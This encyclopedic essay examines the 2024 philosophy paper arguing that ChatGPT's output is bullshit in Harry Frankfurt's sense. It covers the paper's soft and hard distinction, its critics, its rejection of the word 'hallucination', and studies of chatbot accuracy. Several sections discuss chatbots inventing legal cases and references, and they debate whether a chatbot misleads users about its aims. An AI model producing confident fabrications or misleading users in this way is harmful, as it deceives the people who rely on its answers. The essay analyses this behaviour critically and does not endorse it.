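# Joe Slater and the argument that ChatGPT's output is bullshit in Frankfurt's sense

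## Joe Slater, the 2024 paper and Frankfurt's idea of bullshit

"ChatGPT is bullshit" is a philosophy paper that Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, of the University of Glasgow, published in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* in June 2024. They argue that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, produces text with no concern for whether it is true, and that its output is therefore "bullshit" in the technical sense that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the word. They want this term to replace "hallucination", the usual name for a chatbot's confident false statements.

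The paper's title names only ChatGPT, but its claim applies to any chatbot that runs on a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The authors also mention Google's Bard, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's LLaMa. The claim also covers the answers that chatbots get right.

### Slater and his co-authors

Slater is a lecturer in moral and political philosophy. The University of Glasgow's short profile, *Joe Slater* (2024), places his research in normative and applied ethics and mentions work on sports fans, abortion, juries and our duties to the global poor. Much of his writing is about how much morality can demand of people. His 2018 doctoral thesis at St Andrews defends the complaint that some moral theories demand too much and that we should reject or modify them for that reason. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists its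 title as "You want me to do what?!" With Joe Saunders and Martin Sticker, he then examined the same complaint in relation to Kant, in one paper on imperfect duties (2024) and another on perfect duties (2025). The second grants that some of the standard hard cases are a real problem for Kant, but holds that "too demanding" describes the problem poorly.

Little of this work concerned machines. The only exception in the directory before 2024 is a 2017 book chapter on whether androids like Ash, in the film *Alien*, have rights. A 2014 dissertation on recklessness in criminal law is perhaps closer to the later paper than it looks, because "ChatGPT is bullshit" describes Frankfurt's bullshit as a "reckless disregard for the truth".

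Humphries lectures in political theory and is interested in autonomy, political obligation, and anarchist and Marxist thought, according to the University of Glasgow's *James Humphries* (2024). Hicks is a philosopher of science who writes on laws of nature. The names on the paper are in alphabetical order, so their order doesn't show who contributed what.

Slater has kept publishing on AI. *Philosophy Research*, the University of Glasgow philosophy department's list of its output up to July 2026, includes a short 2025 piece by Slater and Humphries on the word "hallucination" and a 2026 reply by all three authors to a critic named Licon. Licon had argued that chatbots' bullshit comes from the bullshit in their training text. The three reply that it comes from the way the programs generate text, whatever text they were trained on.

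Slater's main solo paper on AI, *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI* (2025), is about lawmaking. It starts from Alexander Guerrero's proposal to replace elected politicians with legislatures of about 300 people, each chosen by lot and each responsible for a single area of policy. Guerrero argues that such bodies would track public opinion better and govern better. Slater replies that if only those two results mattered, a good enough AI would beat the lottery too, and he imagines one called Landru whose policies everyone agrees are superior. He thinks something would still be missing, because a community that hands its decisions to Landru no longer authorises them. He compares this to an assistant who orders furniture without asking. The employer has a grievance even if she would have ordered the same furniture. A community could restore authorisation by voting on what the AI proposes,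 but only if it can understand the proposal, so Slater calls for AI whose decisions people can explain. The argument doesn't involve bullshit, but like the 2024 paper, it considers how a machine's output came about and not just how good it is.

### Frankfurt on lying and bullshit

Frankfurt published "On Bullshit" in the journal *Raritan* in 1986, and it became a short, bestselling book in 2005. In the essay, he asks how bullshit differs from lying. He argues that the difference lies in the speaker's attitude toward the truth, and hardly at all in whether the words are false.

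A liar has to pay attention to what he believes is true, because he is trying to steer someone away from it. Frankfurt writes that the bullshitter's "intention is neither to report the truth nor to conceal it", in a passage reprinted at length in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a June 2024 post on the linguists' blog Language Log. Plenty of what the bullshitter says may be true. Fast Company's *Why experts are using the word bullshit to describe AI's flaws* gives the example of a used-car salesman who has some true talking points and some false ones, and would use the same set either way. Frankfurt thought this worse than lying, because the liar at least recognises the authority of the truth by working against it, whereas the bullshitter "pays no attention to it at all".

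There are two conditions in this account, and a good deal of the later dispute comes from running them together.

Bullshit in Frankfurt's sense has two features: the speaker does not care whether what he says is true, and he deceives his audience about what he is doing. A student who writes an essay on a book she has not read may not be trying to plant any false belief about the book, but she hides that she is not really reporting on it. Frankfurt contrasts this with a "bull session", in which people try out opinions they may not hold. Everyone present knows they are doing this, so nobody is deceived, and Frankfurt does not count the talk as bullshit.

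Frankfurt was not consistent about which condition defines bullshit. In the essay, the one indispensable mark of the bullshitter is that he "misrepresents what he is up to". In 2002 Frankfurt replied to the political philosopher G. A. Cohen, who had objected, with certain French Marxists in mind, that text nobody can make clear, whatever its author meant, is another kind of bullshit. Frankfurt agreed that this was bullshit too. But in the same reply he called a "lack of concern with truth" the defining feature of his own kind, and did not make deception part of the definition there.

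Frankfurt's own examples also include indifference to the truth without deception. Fania Pascal, ill in hospital, told her friend Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had been run over. He was disgusted because she could not know how such a dog feels. Frankfurt treats her remark, at least as Wittgenstein heard it, as speaking without regard for the facts. Hicks, Humphries and Slater find it hard to believe that she meant to deceive Wittgenstein about her knowledge of dogs, and that seems right.

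If bullshit requires an intention to deceive, nobody can call a chatbot a bullshitter without first showing that it has intentions. "ChatGPT is bullshit" avoids this problem by distinguishing "soft" bullshit, which lacks an intention to mislead, from "hard" bullshit, which includes one.

The 2024 paper uses what the philosopher James Mahon calls the traditional definition of lying. A person lies by telling someone else something they believe is false, intending the other person to believe it is true. Requiring this intention excludes jokes. Augustine at one stage counted any knowingly false utterance as a lie, which would include a pun about entering a competition that the speaker never entered.

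Comparing this definition with Frankfurt's account shows why a charge of lying is hard to support against software. A liar needs a belief about the matter and an intention about what someone else believes, so anyone who accuses ChatGPT of lying must show that it has both. Indifference to the truth seems easier to show, since it requires only that a concern be absent, but critics dispute this. The definition also differs slightly from Frankfurt's account, which describes lies as false. On the traditional view, a lie can be true if the liar is mistaken about the facts, so a statement's truth or falsity is not enough to show whether it is a lie or bullshit.

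### How a chatbot writes, as the authors described it in 2024

"ChatGPT is bullshit" bases its charge of indifference on a simplified description, from 2024, of how the programs work.

Training comes first. Developers feed the program a very large amount of text, mostly from the internet, and have it guess the next word again and again. Each guess brings positive or negative feedback according to whether it matched the word that really came next. Nobody writes the rules in by hand. What comes out is a statistical model of which words tend to follow which, in what surroundings. (In practice the units are often pieces of words, known as tokens.)

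The model places each word at a point in an abstract space with many dimensions, where words that appear in similar contexts lie close together. When it writes, it also calculates a position for the whole string of words so far. One can loosely think of these positions as the meaning of the word and the content of its context, but the authors warn that nobody knows what kinds of similarity the dimensions represent, or how closely they match what we call meaning.

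The model uses these positions to compute how likely each possible next word is. It then picks one of the more likely words, though not always the most likely, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it has something that looks like a complete reply.

A setting called the temperature controls how adventurous the pick is. The authors describe it only in words, but the usual formula is short. If the model gives each candidate word a score *s*, the probability of choosing that word is

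exp(*s*/*T*) divided by the sum of exp(*s*/*T*) over all the candidates,

where *T* is the temperature. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the model scores Canberra at 2, Sydney at 1 and Melbourne at 0. At a temperature of 1 it writes Canberra about 67 per cent of the time. At a temperature of 2 this falls to about 51 per cent, and at 0.5 it rises to about 87. So raising the temperature makes the text more varied and, as the authors say, more prone to falsehood. That second effect depends on the model having ranked the true answer first. Had it scored Sydney highest, a low temperature would only have made the mistake more regular.

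Nothing in the formula refers to Australia. Slater and his co-authors emphasize that the formula calculates only how likely words are, so a continuation gets no credit for being true. They allow that likely continuations are often true, since people write more truths than falsehoods about most things, and a program that imitates them will do better than chance. But they take the purpose of the procedure to be producing text that reads as if a person had written it.

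"ChatGPT is bullshit" gives examples of ChatGPT inventing sources. In 2023 a lawyer filed a brief he had prepared with ChatGPT, and most of the cases it cited did not exist. Researchers who tried the program as an aid to scientific writing asked for its evidence and got five references, none of them to a real paper.

The description fits the first stage of training well enough, but it leaves out a further stage that OpenAI was already using when it released ChatGPT in 2022. In that stage, people compare the program's answers and the developers adjust it towards the answers those people prefer. Human raters may well prefer true answers, so the omission bears on whether "indifferent" is the right word. The authors knew of OpenAI's plans to train models in step-by-step reasoning, but they doubted that this would solve the problem of accuracy and wondered whether the result would still be a large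 language model or "some broader form of AI".

### Who had said it before

The comparison with Frankfurt was about eighteen months old by then. On 6 December 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's release, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor posted *ChatGPT is a bullshit generator* on the blog now called AI as Normal Technology. They took Frankfurt's bullshit to be speech that aims to persuade without regard for the truth, and called ChatGPT the greatest bullshitter ever by that measure. This reading is looser than the one in Frankfurt's essay, since it adds the aim of persuading and leaves out the speaker's deception about what they are doing.

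Narayanan and Kapoor made the practical point that a reader who does not already know the answer cannot tell a good reply from a bad one, because both sound equally sure. They described how Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, had to ban ChatGPT's answers within a week. They also said the program would be useful for tasks where the user can easily check the result, where truth does not matter, as in fiction, or where the training text itself contains a reliable guide, as in translation. Ethan Mollick, who teaches management at the Wharton School, put more emphasis on its usefulness in a reply that day, which appears in Upcarta's entry for the post (2022). He had shown ChatGPT to a law-firm partner, a fund operator, an educator and a game designer, and all of them immediately saw uses for it.

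Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in the post that models seemed to pick up "some capacity to discern truth" as a by-product of learning to sound convincing. They cited a model that did far better than chance when researchers asked it to judge its own answers. This makes it harder to call the programs simply indifferent to truth.

The word spread quickly. In January 2023 Narayanan told the journalist Julia Angwin that others were also calling ChatGPT a bullshit generator (Angwin 2023, *Decoding the Hype About AI*). The Indian magazine Frontline adopted his usage the same year. In April the biologists Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu went further, arguing in *ChatGPT Isn't 'Hallucinating.' It's Bullshitting* that chatbots that confidently assert false facts are not malfunctioning or hallucinating. The University of Glasgow lists the Glasgow authors' own July 2024 article for *Scientific American*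 under almost exactly the same title.

Some readers were unimpressed. "Is this supposed to be a new insight?" asked one commenter under the Language Log post, about four days after the paper came out. Another said he had been making the point for well over a year.

That summer, Times Higher Education reported in *Blind faith tech bros driving cheating, say ChatGPT critics* that the paper had been read more than 400,000 times since early June, a very high number for a ten-page article in an ethics journal. The title and the timing must have helped, as universities were in the middle of marking and worried about essays that students had not written. On 11 July 2024 the journal issued a correction that fixed some cross-references, a garbled sentence about databases, a misspelt surname and two entries in the bibliography, but did not change the argument.

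Earlier writers had applied Frankfurt's word in a sentence or two and moved on to what chatbots were good or bad for. Hicks, Humphries and Slater mainly contributed the philosophical work. They went back to the two conditions, asked which of them a program could meet, and built an argument meant to hold whether or not ChatGPT has intentions.

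## Soft and hard bullshit: the authors' argument

Frankfurt wavered over whether a bullshitter has to deceive anyone about what he is doing. Hicks, Humphries and Slater deal with this by making bullshit a genus with two species:

- Bullshit, in general, is any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to whether it is true.
- Hard bullshit is bullshit that the speaker produces with the intention of misleading the audience about his agenda.
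- Soft bullshit is bullshit that the speaker produces without that intention.

The "agenda" is what the speaker is trying to do, rather than what he is talking about. In *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit*, a recorded explanation of the paper, Humphries gives the example of a politician who talks about "this great country". The politician doesn't care whether the country is great. He wants power but wants the audience to think he has deep principles, so his bullshit is hard.

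### Why the authors split the concept

Some of Frankfurt's own examples, such as Fania Pascal's remark about the run-over dog, seem to involve no such deception. Another is advertising, which Frankfurt thought supplied some of the purest bullshit there is. He discussed Marlboro adverts which suggested that smokers are as brave as cowboys. The authors doubt that the advertisers were pretending to believe this. Everyone expects adverts to be misleading, and an advert can work without anyone believing it, by making people associate a brand of cigarette with cowboys.

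Advertising is difficult to classify, though. In his recording, Humphries groups advertisers with politicians as examples of hard bullshit. The cowboy doesn't belong there, but some advertisers probably do, such as those who disguise an advert as medical advice.

Slater and his co-authors also appeal to the harm that bullshit does. Frankfurt feared it because civilised life depends on people respecting the difference between true and false. Someone who talks for the sake of talking weakens that respect whether or not he hides what he is doing. A general category is also practical because it lets us call something bullshit without first working out what the speaker secretly wanted.

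The wider definition creates a problem that the paper mentions only in a footnote. Frankfurt held that a bull session isn't bullshit, because it fools nobody. If the definition doesn't require deception, that reason no longer applies, and a bull session looks like soft bullshit. Routledge (2025), a political theorist at Liverpool, makes a similar point in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*. An actor rehearsing a script and someone singing a song are both indifferent to whether their words are true, but neither is bullshitting. Routledge concludes that the concept fails without an ulterior motive.

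A narrower reading of "utterance" would exclude the actor. Wyatt, in *Output first*, a talk on the debate, suggests that the authors must mean assertions, because a question is neither true nor false and nobody bullshits merely by asking one. An actor doesn't assert his lines either. But this reading also excludes much of what chatbots produce. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) argues that nobody expects an apology to track the truth as an assertion should, so Frankfurt's exact charge doesn't apply to a chatbot's apology. The same presumably goes for a poem or a short story written to order. "ChatGPT is bullshit" is therefore best read as a claim about the program's statements of fact.

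### The argument by cases

The authors aren't confident that ChatGPT has any intentions, so they offer an argument that is supposed to work either way. It runs roughly as follows:

1. An utterance is bullshit if its speaker is indifferent to whether it is true.
2. Either ChatGPT has intentions or it does not.
3. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths or to hide them, so it is indifferent to whether its output is true.
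4. If it has intentions, they follow its design, and its designers aimed at convincing text, not accurate text. So it is again indifferent.
5. Either way, then, ChatGPT's output is bullshit.

The words "or to hide them" are needed because a liar doesn't intend to convey truths either, yet he isn't indifferent to them. A program with no intentions can't be trying to hide truths, so it meets this condition too.

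The claim about design is less secure than the authors suggest. They base it on next-word prediction, but a speaker can aim to be both convincing and accurate, as a good weather forecaster does. Their popular version in Scientific American, *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, mentions the human raters whom the paper leaves out, and describes them as judging whether the output is "sensible speech". If the raters also reward truth, a system that has intentions might have acquired an intention to be accurate.

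The conclusion also contains a small slip, though it does little damage to the argument. The authors say that ChatGPT is "at minimum" a soft bullshitter, but soft bullshit excludes any intention to mislead about one's agenda. They then argue that if ChatGPT has intentions, it has exactly that one, which would make its bullshit hard. So if the premises hold, they have shown that ChatGPT produces bullshit in the general sense, either soft or hard.

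The argument does not depend on an answer being false. ChatGPT produces correct and incorrect answers by the same process, so if indifference to truth makes the incorrect ones bullshit, it makes the correct ones bullshit too. Greater accuracy would not, by itself, change this conclusion. As with human bullshitters, the true parts help make the rest convincing.

Wyatt gives an example of how strange this can look. He gave Claude a draft article and got back a referee's report that identified real flaws he had missed. By the authors' definition, that report is as much bullshit as a list of articles that don't exist. The authors can accept this because they use the word to warn about how the text was produced, but then the word doesn't help users tell good answers from bad ones.

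### Rocks and calculators

The authors raise an awkward objection to their own argument. If ChatGPT is indifferent simply because it can't care about anything, then so is a rock, and it would be absurd to call a rock a bullshitter. A book isn't a bullshitter either, even if it contains bullshit.

They reply that ChatGPT, unlike a rock or a book, produces text itself and appears to perform speech acts independently of its users and designers. Its sentences are usually meaningful, and its function is to give them what the comedian Stephen Colbert called "truthiness", the feel of being true.

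Philosophers disagree about whether the sentences are meaningful. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that a speaker's intentions help to determine what words mean on a given occasion, for instance which of several things a name refers to, and that language models lack the intentions required. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues that a chatbot's sentences have meaning because engineers built it to reproduce patterns that trace back to how people in our linguistic communities use words. This is a low standard, since it requires no mental states, but it seems to be enough here. When a chatbot cites a court case that never happened, anyone who looks it up finds that the sentence is false, whether or not the program meant anything by it. The authors can also fall back on what the philosopher Fintan Mallory calls fictionalism,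 the view that even if the outputs are strictly meaningless, we can talk about them as if they made claims.

The appeal to function changes the argument more. A pocket calculator has no intentions, so it doesn't intend to convey truths, and what it displays is meaningful. By the reasoning about a ChatGPT without intentions, the calculator is a soft bullshitter, which is hardly better than calling the rock one. The calculator's function exempts it, because its makers built it to give right answers, whereas ChatGPT's makers, on the authors' account, built it to give convincing ones.

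So for machines, the authors need a definition closer to this: a system produces soft bullshit if it makes meaningful statements and its function is to make them seem true, whether or not they are. This definition is better than the official one, but it means they can't reach their conclusion just from ChatGPT's lack of a mind. They need the claim about its design for both soft and hard bullshit, which makes the argument harder to make than it looked.

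*The Polite Liar* (2025) starts from this functional idea. It counts any process as bullshit if it generates assertions and rewards them for seeming convincing, regardless of accuracy, and it calls the result "bullshit without bullshitter". Whether a chatbot's output counts as bullshit then depends on what its training rewards, which people can investigate without settling whether it has a mind.

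### The bullshit machine and the student essay

The authors say that even if we don't treat ChatGPT as a speaker, it is still a "bullshit machine". In their view, the bullshitter is then the user, who doesn't care whether the output is true but wants a reader to believe it.

The authors give the example of a student who has ChatGPT write an essay. She cares somewhat about the content, since a recipe for Bakewell tarts would be no use to her if she had asked for an essay on the philosophy of science. But her concern is whether the essay will pass, and she wants the marker to think that an interested and attentive person wrote it. This is hard bullshit by the authors' definition, and because the intention to mislead is the student's, the example doesn't require attributing a mind to ChatGPT. In an update to his Language Log post on the paper, Mark Liberman expressed a similar idea with the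 phrase "Frankfurtian bullshit by proxy".

The authors place ChatGPT somewhere between a pen and a human bullshitter, and suggest that it may be an "originator" of bullshit. People write bullshit with pens, but we don't call pens bullshit machines, because a pen creates nothing until someone moves it. A dictionary is a little closer to ChatGPT. The authors have all marked essays in which a student had plainly used a dictionary to find impressive words. The result may well be bullshit, but the student chose where each word went, and the dictionary isn't a bullshit artist. A student who uses ChatGPT supplies a title, and the program writes the sentences, claims and references.

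This suggestion brings back the problem that the "bullshit machine" was meant to avoid. Frankfurt held that a person who repeats a claim passes on bullshit if its originator was unconcerned with the truth. The student didn't originate the claims in her essay. If the program did, we have to ask again whether a program can be unconcerned with the truth.

The authors infer that the student is indifferent to accuracy, since otherwise she wouldn't use a program notorious for inventing sources. This inference is hasty, because students may have other reasons for using it. In their interview with Times Higher Education, the authors suggested that misguided optimism about technology could explain why students turn to AI for essays. A student who believes the hype may think the program is reliable, in which case she is misinformed rather than indifferent. Others know its faults and allow for them.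 Routledge cites a 2025 survey in which 88 per cent of undergraduates had used generative AI for an assessment, and it's hard to believe that none of them cared whether what they handed in was true.

If the student looks up every reference, throws out the invented ones and keeps only the claims she can support, she is no longer indifferent to the truth, so she isn't a bullshitter. Oddly, a sentence that was bullshit on her screen is then no longer bullshit in her essay. The same thing happens when a reporter confirms a rumour that somebody started without caring whether it was true.

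Slater's comments elsewhere fit this reading. In a short recording, *Truth, Verification and LLMs*, he says that a language model is "not a source for truth" because it doesn't verify things with the real world, and that people who rely on it heavily for research or essays fail in their "verification duties". If verification is missing, the user can supply it. The student may still be cheating if she passes the essay off as her own work, but that is a separate fault from failing to verify it.

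### The case for hard bullshit

ChatGPT itself would be a hard bullshitter only if it intended to mislead people. The authors don't think it has intentions in quite the way humans do, but they think the program's function is close enough to an intention.

A heart has the function of pumping blood because natural selection favoured hearts that pumped. Some philosophers of mind think this kind of selection also explains how mental states come to be about things. The authors say that ChatGPT went through something similar to artificial selection, as its developers repeatedly adjusted it to make its text more humanlike, and that its function is therefore to imitate human speech. If this function counts as an intention, they argue, the intention is to come across as a normal conversational partner with beliefs and aims. ChatGPT would then be "trying to seem like something that has an agenda",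 when in many cases it has none, and that would be hard bullshit.

The argument is weak where it moves from imitation to deception. A flight simulator imitates flight, but its function isn't to make anyone think they have left the ground. When developers train a model to predict the next word, they reward it for matching the text, and there is no reader for it to fool.

It is also unclear that ChatGPT's function is imitation. In *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, his longer reply to the paper, Routledge (2025) draws on rival philosophical accounts of function. One, from Larry Wright in 1973, defines a thing's function as the effect that explains why the thing is there. ChatGPT is there partly because people find its answers useful, and a useful answer to a factual question usually has to be true. Another, from Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas, ties an artefact's function to people's plans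 for using it, and few people plan to use ChatGPT to be fooled into thinking they are with another person.

The authors' other argument uses the intentional stance, Daniel Dennett's name for predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. For example, you can predict a chess computer's moves by assuming it wants to win, without knowing anything about its code. Because ChatGPT was built with machine learning, even its developers aren't sure exactly how it produces its replies, so the stance is tempting here too. The authors argue that we'll predict its replies badly if we assume it wants to tell the truth, and better if we assume it wants to pass for a person, because we'll then expect it to produce a plausible reference whether or not a real one exists.

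But we can predict the fake references just as well by assuming only that ChatGPT wants to produce plausible text. On Dennett's approach, attributing a wish to deceive the reader is justified only if it improves our predictions. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), an empirical study that takes up the soft and hard categories, goes further than the authors by treating AI systems as agents that can bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense.

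The authors are more cautious about hard bullshit than about soft bullshit. They are "quite certain" that ChatGPT doesn't intend to convey truths, and they say without qualification that it is at least a soft bullshitter or a bullshit machine. Their claim about hard bullshit depends on controversial views about the mind. Hicks, in *For Media Students and Professionals*, says they argue for it only "guardedly".

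But they don't quite agree on what it depends on. Hicks, like the paper, appeals to the task people programmed ChatGPT to perform, and grants that it has no mind or goals in the sense that we do. Humphries says in his recording that if the models are conscious, they are hard bullshitters, and adds that he doesn't believe the "wildest speculations" about them approaching artificial general intelligence. The paper explicitly sets consciousness aside.

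At one point the authors drop the condition altogether. They write that, whether or not the program has intentions, there is an attempt to deceive "somewhere along the line", and that this justifies calling the output hard bullshit. That is right about the student's essay, where the student does the deceiving, but it's much less clear when someone asks ChatGPT a question at home and reads the answer.

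### Chatbots that say they are AI

It is hard to say what ChatGPT would be deceiving that person about. According to the paper, the program's task is to make readers think that the text comes from a being with intentions and beliefs. Hicks describes the task as conversing in a way that people can't distinguish from a human's. But OpenAI sells ChatGPT as an AI, and the program says so when users ask. If the alleged deception is that ChatGPT poses as a human, the charge fails for ordinary use, though it could still apply to a bot that someone runs under a human name.

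A different version of the charge still holds. The authors also say that ChatGPT's design gives the impression of a concern for truth, and a user can know that ChatGPT is a program and still assume it is reporting facts it has found. The lawyer who filed the invented cases, for example, knew he was using ChatGPT. In Scientific American, the authors mention the ELIZA effect, people's tendency to attribute human features to computer programs, named after a 1960s chatbot. Their extreme case is a Google employee who knew he was dealing with one of the company's chatbots but came to believe it was sentient.

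These people were misled, but hard bullshit requires an intention to mislead them. One commenter on the Language Log post thought the readers were deceiving themselves and proposed "bullshitting oneself" as a better description. The authors come close to this view when they concede in Scientific American that even the idea of ChatGPT holding a conversation with us may be "a bit of a pretense". If the user knows this is a pretence, the exchange starts to look like one of Frankfurt's bull sessions. But she would also have to treat the program's statements as ones nobody has vouched for. The lawyer knew he was using an AI and still put its statements in a court filing.

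## Why the authors reject the word "hallucination"

In 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel complained that the lawyer's ChatGPT brief cited "bogus judicial decisions, with bogus quotes and bogus internal citations". The usual explanation is that ChatGPT hallucinated the cases. Hicks, Humphries and Slater think this description is inaccurate and harmful.

### Macbeth's dagger

Someone who hallucinates seems to see or hear something that isn't there. In Scientific American, the three authors use the example of Macbeth, who sees a dagger floating towards him. His eyesight is normally reliable because it connects him to what is in front of him, but here it has gone wrong.

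Hallucination is a kind of misperception, and ChatGPT doesn't perceive court cases. It produced the fake cases by picking likely words one after another, exactly as it does when it names a real case. The word "hallucination" suggests a lapse in a system that usually keeps track of the world, and the authors think ChatGPT never does that except indirectly.

The point about perception seems right for a program that handles only text, but it is less clearly right for newer models that also take in images. If one of these models reports a dagger in a photograph of an empty table, its error is at least a bit like Macbeth's hallucination of a dagger.

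The fact that ChatGPT produces true and false outputs by the same process proves less than the authors want. A weather forecaster uses the same method on the days she is right and the days she is wrong, and nobody concludes that she has no interest in the weather. Philosophers also disagree about whether hallucinating is a different kind of state from seeing. Disjunctivists think it is, while their opponents think both can involve the same kind of experience and differ only in how that experience is connected to the world. On the second view, a false output could share its process with the true ones and still resemble a hallucination. The shared process does show that the fake cases weren't a malfunction, so looking for a fault that caused them would be a waste of time.

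### Who gets the blame

In Scientific American, the authors give three reasons why the word matters. The first is that a misleading term gives the public a wrong idea of how the technology works, which the authors consider bad in itself. The second is that such a term affects how people behave around the technology, as when the phrase "self-driving" gave drivers a false sense of security. The third is that hallucinating is something people do, so the word encourages users to think of the program as a person.

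Their third reason is that the word seems to put the fault on the program, even though a lawyer filed those cases without checking them and a company sold him a product that writes convincing citations whether or not the cases exist. The authors expect blame to matter more as chatbots spread into areas such as health care. The technology journalist Benj Edwards had similarly complained in 2023 that the word lets developers blame the model for its faulty output.

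Developers have been slow to give up the word "hallucination". In a footnote to its GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI conceded that "hallucinations" might make the model sound human, but it kept using the term, as Pantsar and Fabry (2024) point out in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*. They suspect a commercial motive, since "hallucination" sounds better than "mistake" in a competitive market.

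These are plausible predictions about how people respond to a word, but the authors support them with analogies. They don't report any experiment in which people who read "hallucination" trusted a chatbot more, or blamed its maker less, than people who read "bullshit".

### Why not "confabulation"?

Edwards preferred "confabulation", the psychologists' term for filling a gap in memory with something false without intending to deceive anyone. This is better than "hallucination" in some ways, because it doesn't imply that the program sees anything, and "filling a gap with something plausible" fairly describes the fake cases.

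Hicks, Humphries and Slater also reject the word "confabulation". Like "hallucination", it comes from human psychology. It also suggests that ChatGPT does something different when it goes wrong, as if it remembered the real cases and made up only the missing ones, when it predicts the next word every time. A person who confabulates is otherwise trying to tell you what they remember, but the authors don't think ChatGPT is trying to pass on accurate information even when its output is accurate.

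Pantsar and Fabry agree that "confabulation" is the wrong term. They add that, in the sense that relates to memory, it concerns episodes from a person's own past, which ChatGPT does not have.

### Do we need a metaphor at all?

Pantsar and Fabry then make the same criticism of "bullshit". They use George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's theory that a metaphor helps us understand an unfamiliar thing by matching its parts with those of a familiar one. A metaphor can fail because the two things are too different, because nobody can match their parts, or because the supposedly familiar thing is itself unclear.

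Pantsar and Fabry think "hallucination" is the wrong word for three reasons. First, researchers don't agree on what hallucinations are. Second, hallucinating requires conscious experience, and Pantsar and Fabry see no evidence that chatbots have any. Third, hallucination is a matter of perception, whereas producing sentences is a kind of action.

These critics say that "bullshit" also humanises the program, and that even soft bullshit presupposes a speaker with an agenda. On hard bullshit, they accuse Slater and his co-authors of changing the subject, first from whether ChatGPT has intentions to whether we ascribe them to it, and then from the chatbot to its developers. They prefer to call a false output "inaccurate", "factually incorrect" or just "wrong".

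The objection about soft bullshit isn't convincing, because the definition only requires that the speaker not intend to mislead anyone about an agenda, and something with no agenda meets that condition. The objection about hard bullshit is better, for reasons covered in the discussion of the intentional stance.

Pantsar and Fabry's plain words, such as "wrong", work well for describing the mistakes in the court cases. But Slater and his co-authors want a word for the way ChatGPT produces text, including its correct answers, and "wrong" applies only to the incorrect ones.

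Tigard (2025), in *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm*, is less hostile to the word "bullshit" but thinks recent accounts conclude too quickly that language models are bullshitting. He argues that to call bullshit properly, you have to understand how the models work and what they produce, and be able to recognise bullshit. This still allows people to call bullshit on particular outputs or on inflated claims about AI, which is closer to how most people use the phrase.

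### What to tell students

The authors hoped that calling ChatGPT's output "bullshit" would help in universities. Hicks told Times Higher Education in July 2024 that the word might dissuade students from using an untrustworthy technology. He thought that students who came to class unprepared were handing their thinking over to a program that acts as if it understands things, even though the students "probably understand things better than they think". He had also been giving many more C and D marks to first- and second-year students, and put this down mostly to AI.

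Slater's own advice about "verification duties", which he applies to ordinary communication as well as essays, is less of a deterrent. The lawyer could have used ChatGPT and still followed this advice by looking up the cases before filing them.

Routledge thinks the word "bullshit" makes teaching worse. He divides universities' responses to AI into three camps. "Prohibitionists" ban it from assessments and try to catch offenders. "Diversionists" set tasks that AI can't yet do, or go back to supervised exams. "Critical inclusionists", whom he supports, let students use it and teach them how it works and how to question what it produces. He thinks that condemning everything a chatbot writes as bullshit encourages the first two camps.

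He thinks neither of them will get far. Researchers at the University of Reading submitted AI-written coursework in a range of modules, and markers missed 94 per cent of it and graded it about half a classification above the average student's work. AI will soon be able to do the tasks it now fails, and returning to exams brings back rote learning. Routledge would prefer narrower insults, such as "botsplaining" for a confident but baseless explanation and "botlicking" for flattery that discourages students from thinking critically.

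If, as the Reading result suggests, markers miss nearly all AI-written work and it scores well, the C and D essays Hicks noticed were probably not a fair sample. There is also little sign that the word "bullshit" has put students off using AI. In Routledge's 2025 survey, 88 per cent of undergraduates had used it for an assessment, up from 53 per cent in 2024. The share might have risen further without the paper, but the paper can't have been a strong deterrent.

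Routledge's case against the word "bullshit" is weaker against Slater. A teacher can tell students that a chatbot is a bullshitter and then show them how to check what it writes, which is roughly what the critical inclusionists recommend.

### Did connecting chatbots to search fail?

The authors' most testable objection to "hallucination" is that it suggests the wrong fixes. If a program is seeing sources that don't exist, the obvious fix is to connect it to real ones, but they wrote in 2024 that attempts to do this had failed.

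Slater and his co-authors described two ways of using a database to make a model more accurate. Developers can train the model on the database, but this only makes its text more like the database and doesn't guarantee that it will reproduce the facts. Or they can let the model send queries to a database or search engine and write its reply from the results. Slater and his co-authors argued that this second method is unreliable because the model writes its queries the way it writes everything else, by producing something that looks right. It may send the wrong query or misinterpret the results. GPT-4 got moderately better at simple mathematics when researchers connected it to the software Wolfram Alpha, but it often couldn't put a problem into a form the software could use.

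"Failed" was too strong a word even then. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites studies going back to 2020 in which access to search or documents reduced false output.

More recent results depend heavily on the questions asked. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) put 249 questions about capital cities to several AI search systems. All of them scored 100 per cent except Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, which gave Atlanta as the capital of the country Georgia. But one of the systems that scored 100 per cent ran no searches, so the model may not need search for questions this easy.

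Questions about news are much harder for AI assistants. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers about current affairs from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a report by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31 per cent of all answers and 72 per cent of Gemini's. The German broadcaster DW, which took part, reported major factual errors in 20 per cent of answers.

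In August 2026 chatbots did well on a different test. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, wrote 30 questions based on false stories that Russia, China and Iran had spread. One asked why Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The six chatbots handled the questions better than the four search engines, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*. Huo (2026) adds that the AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots, in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*.

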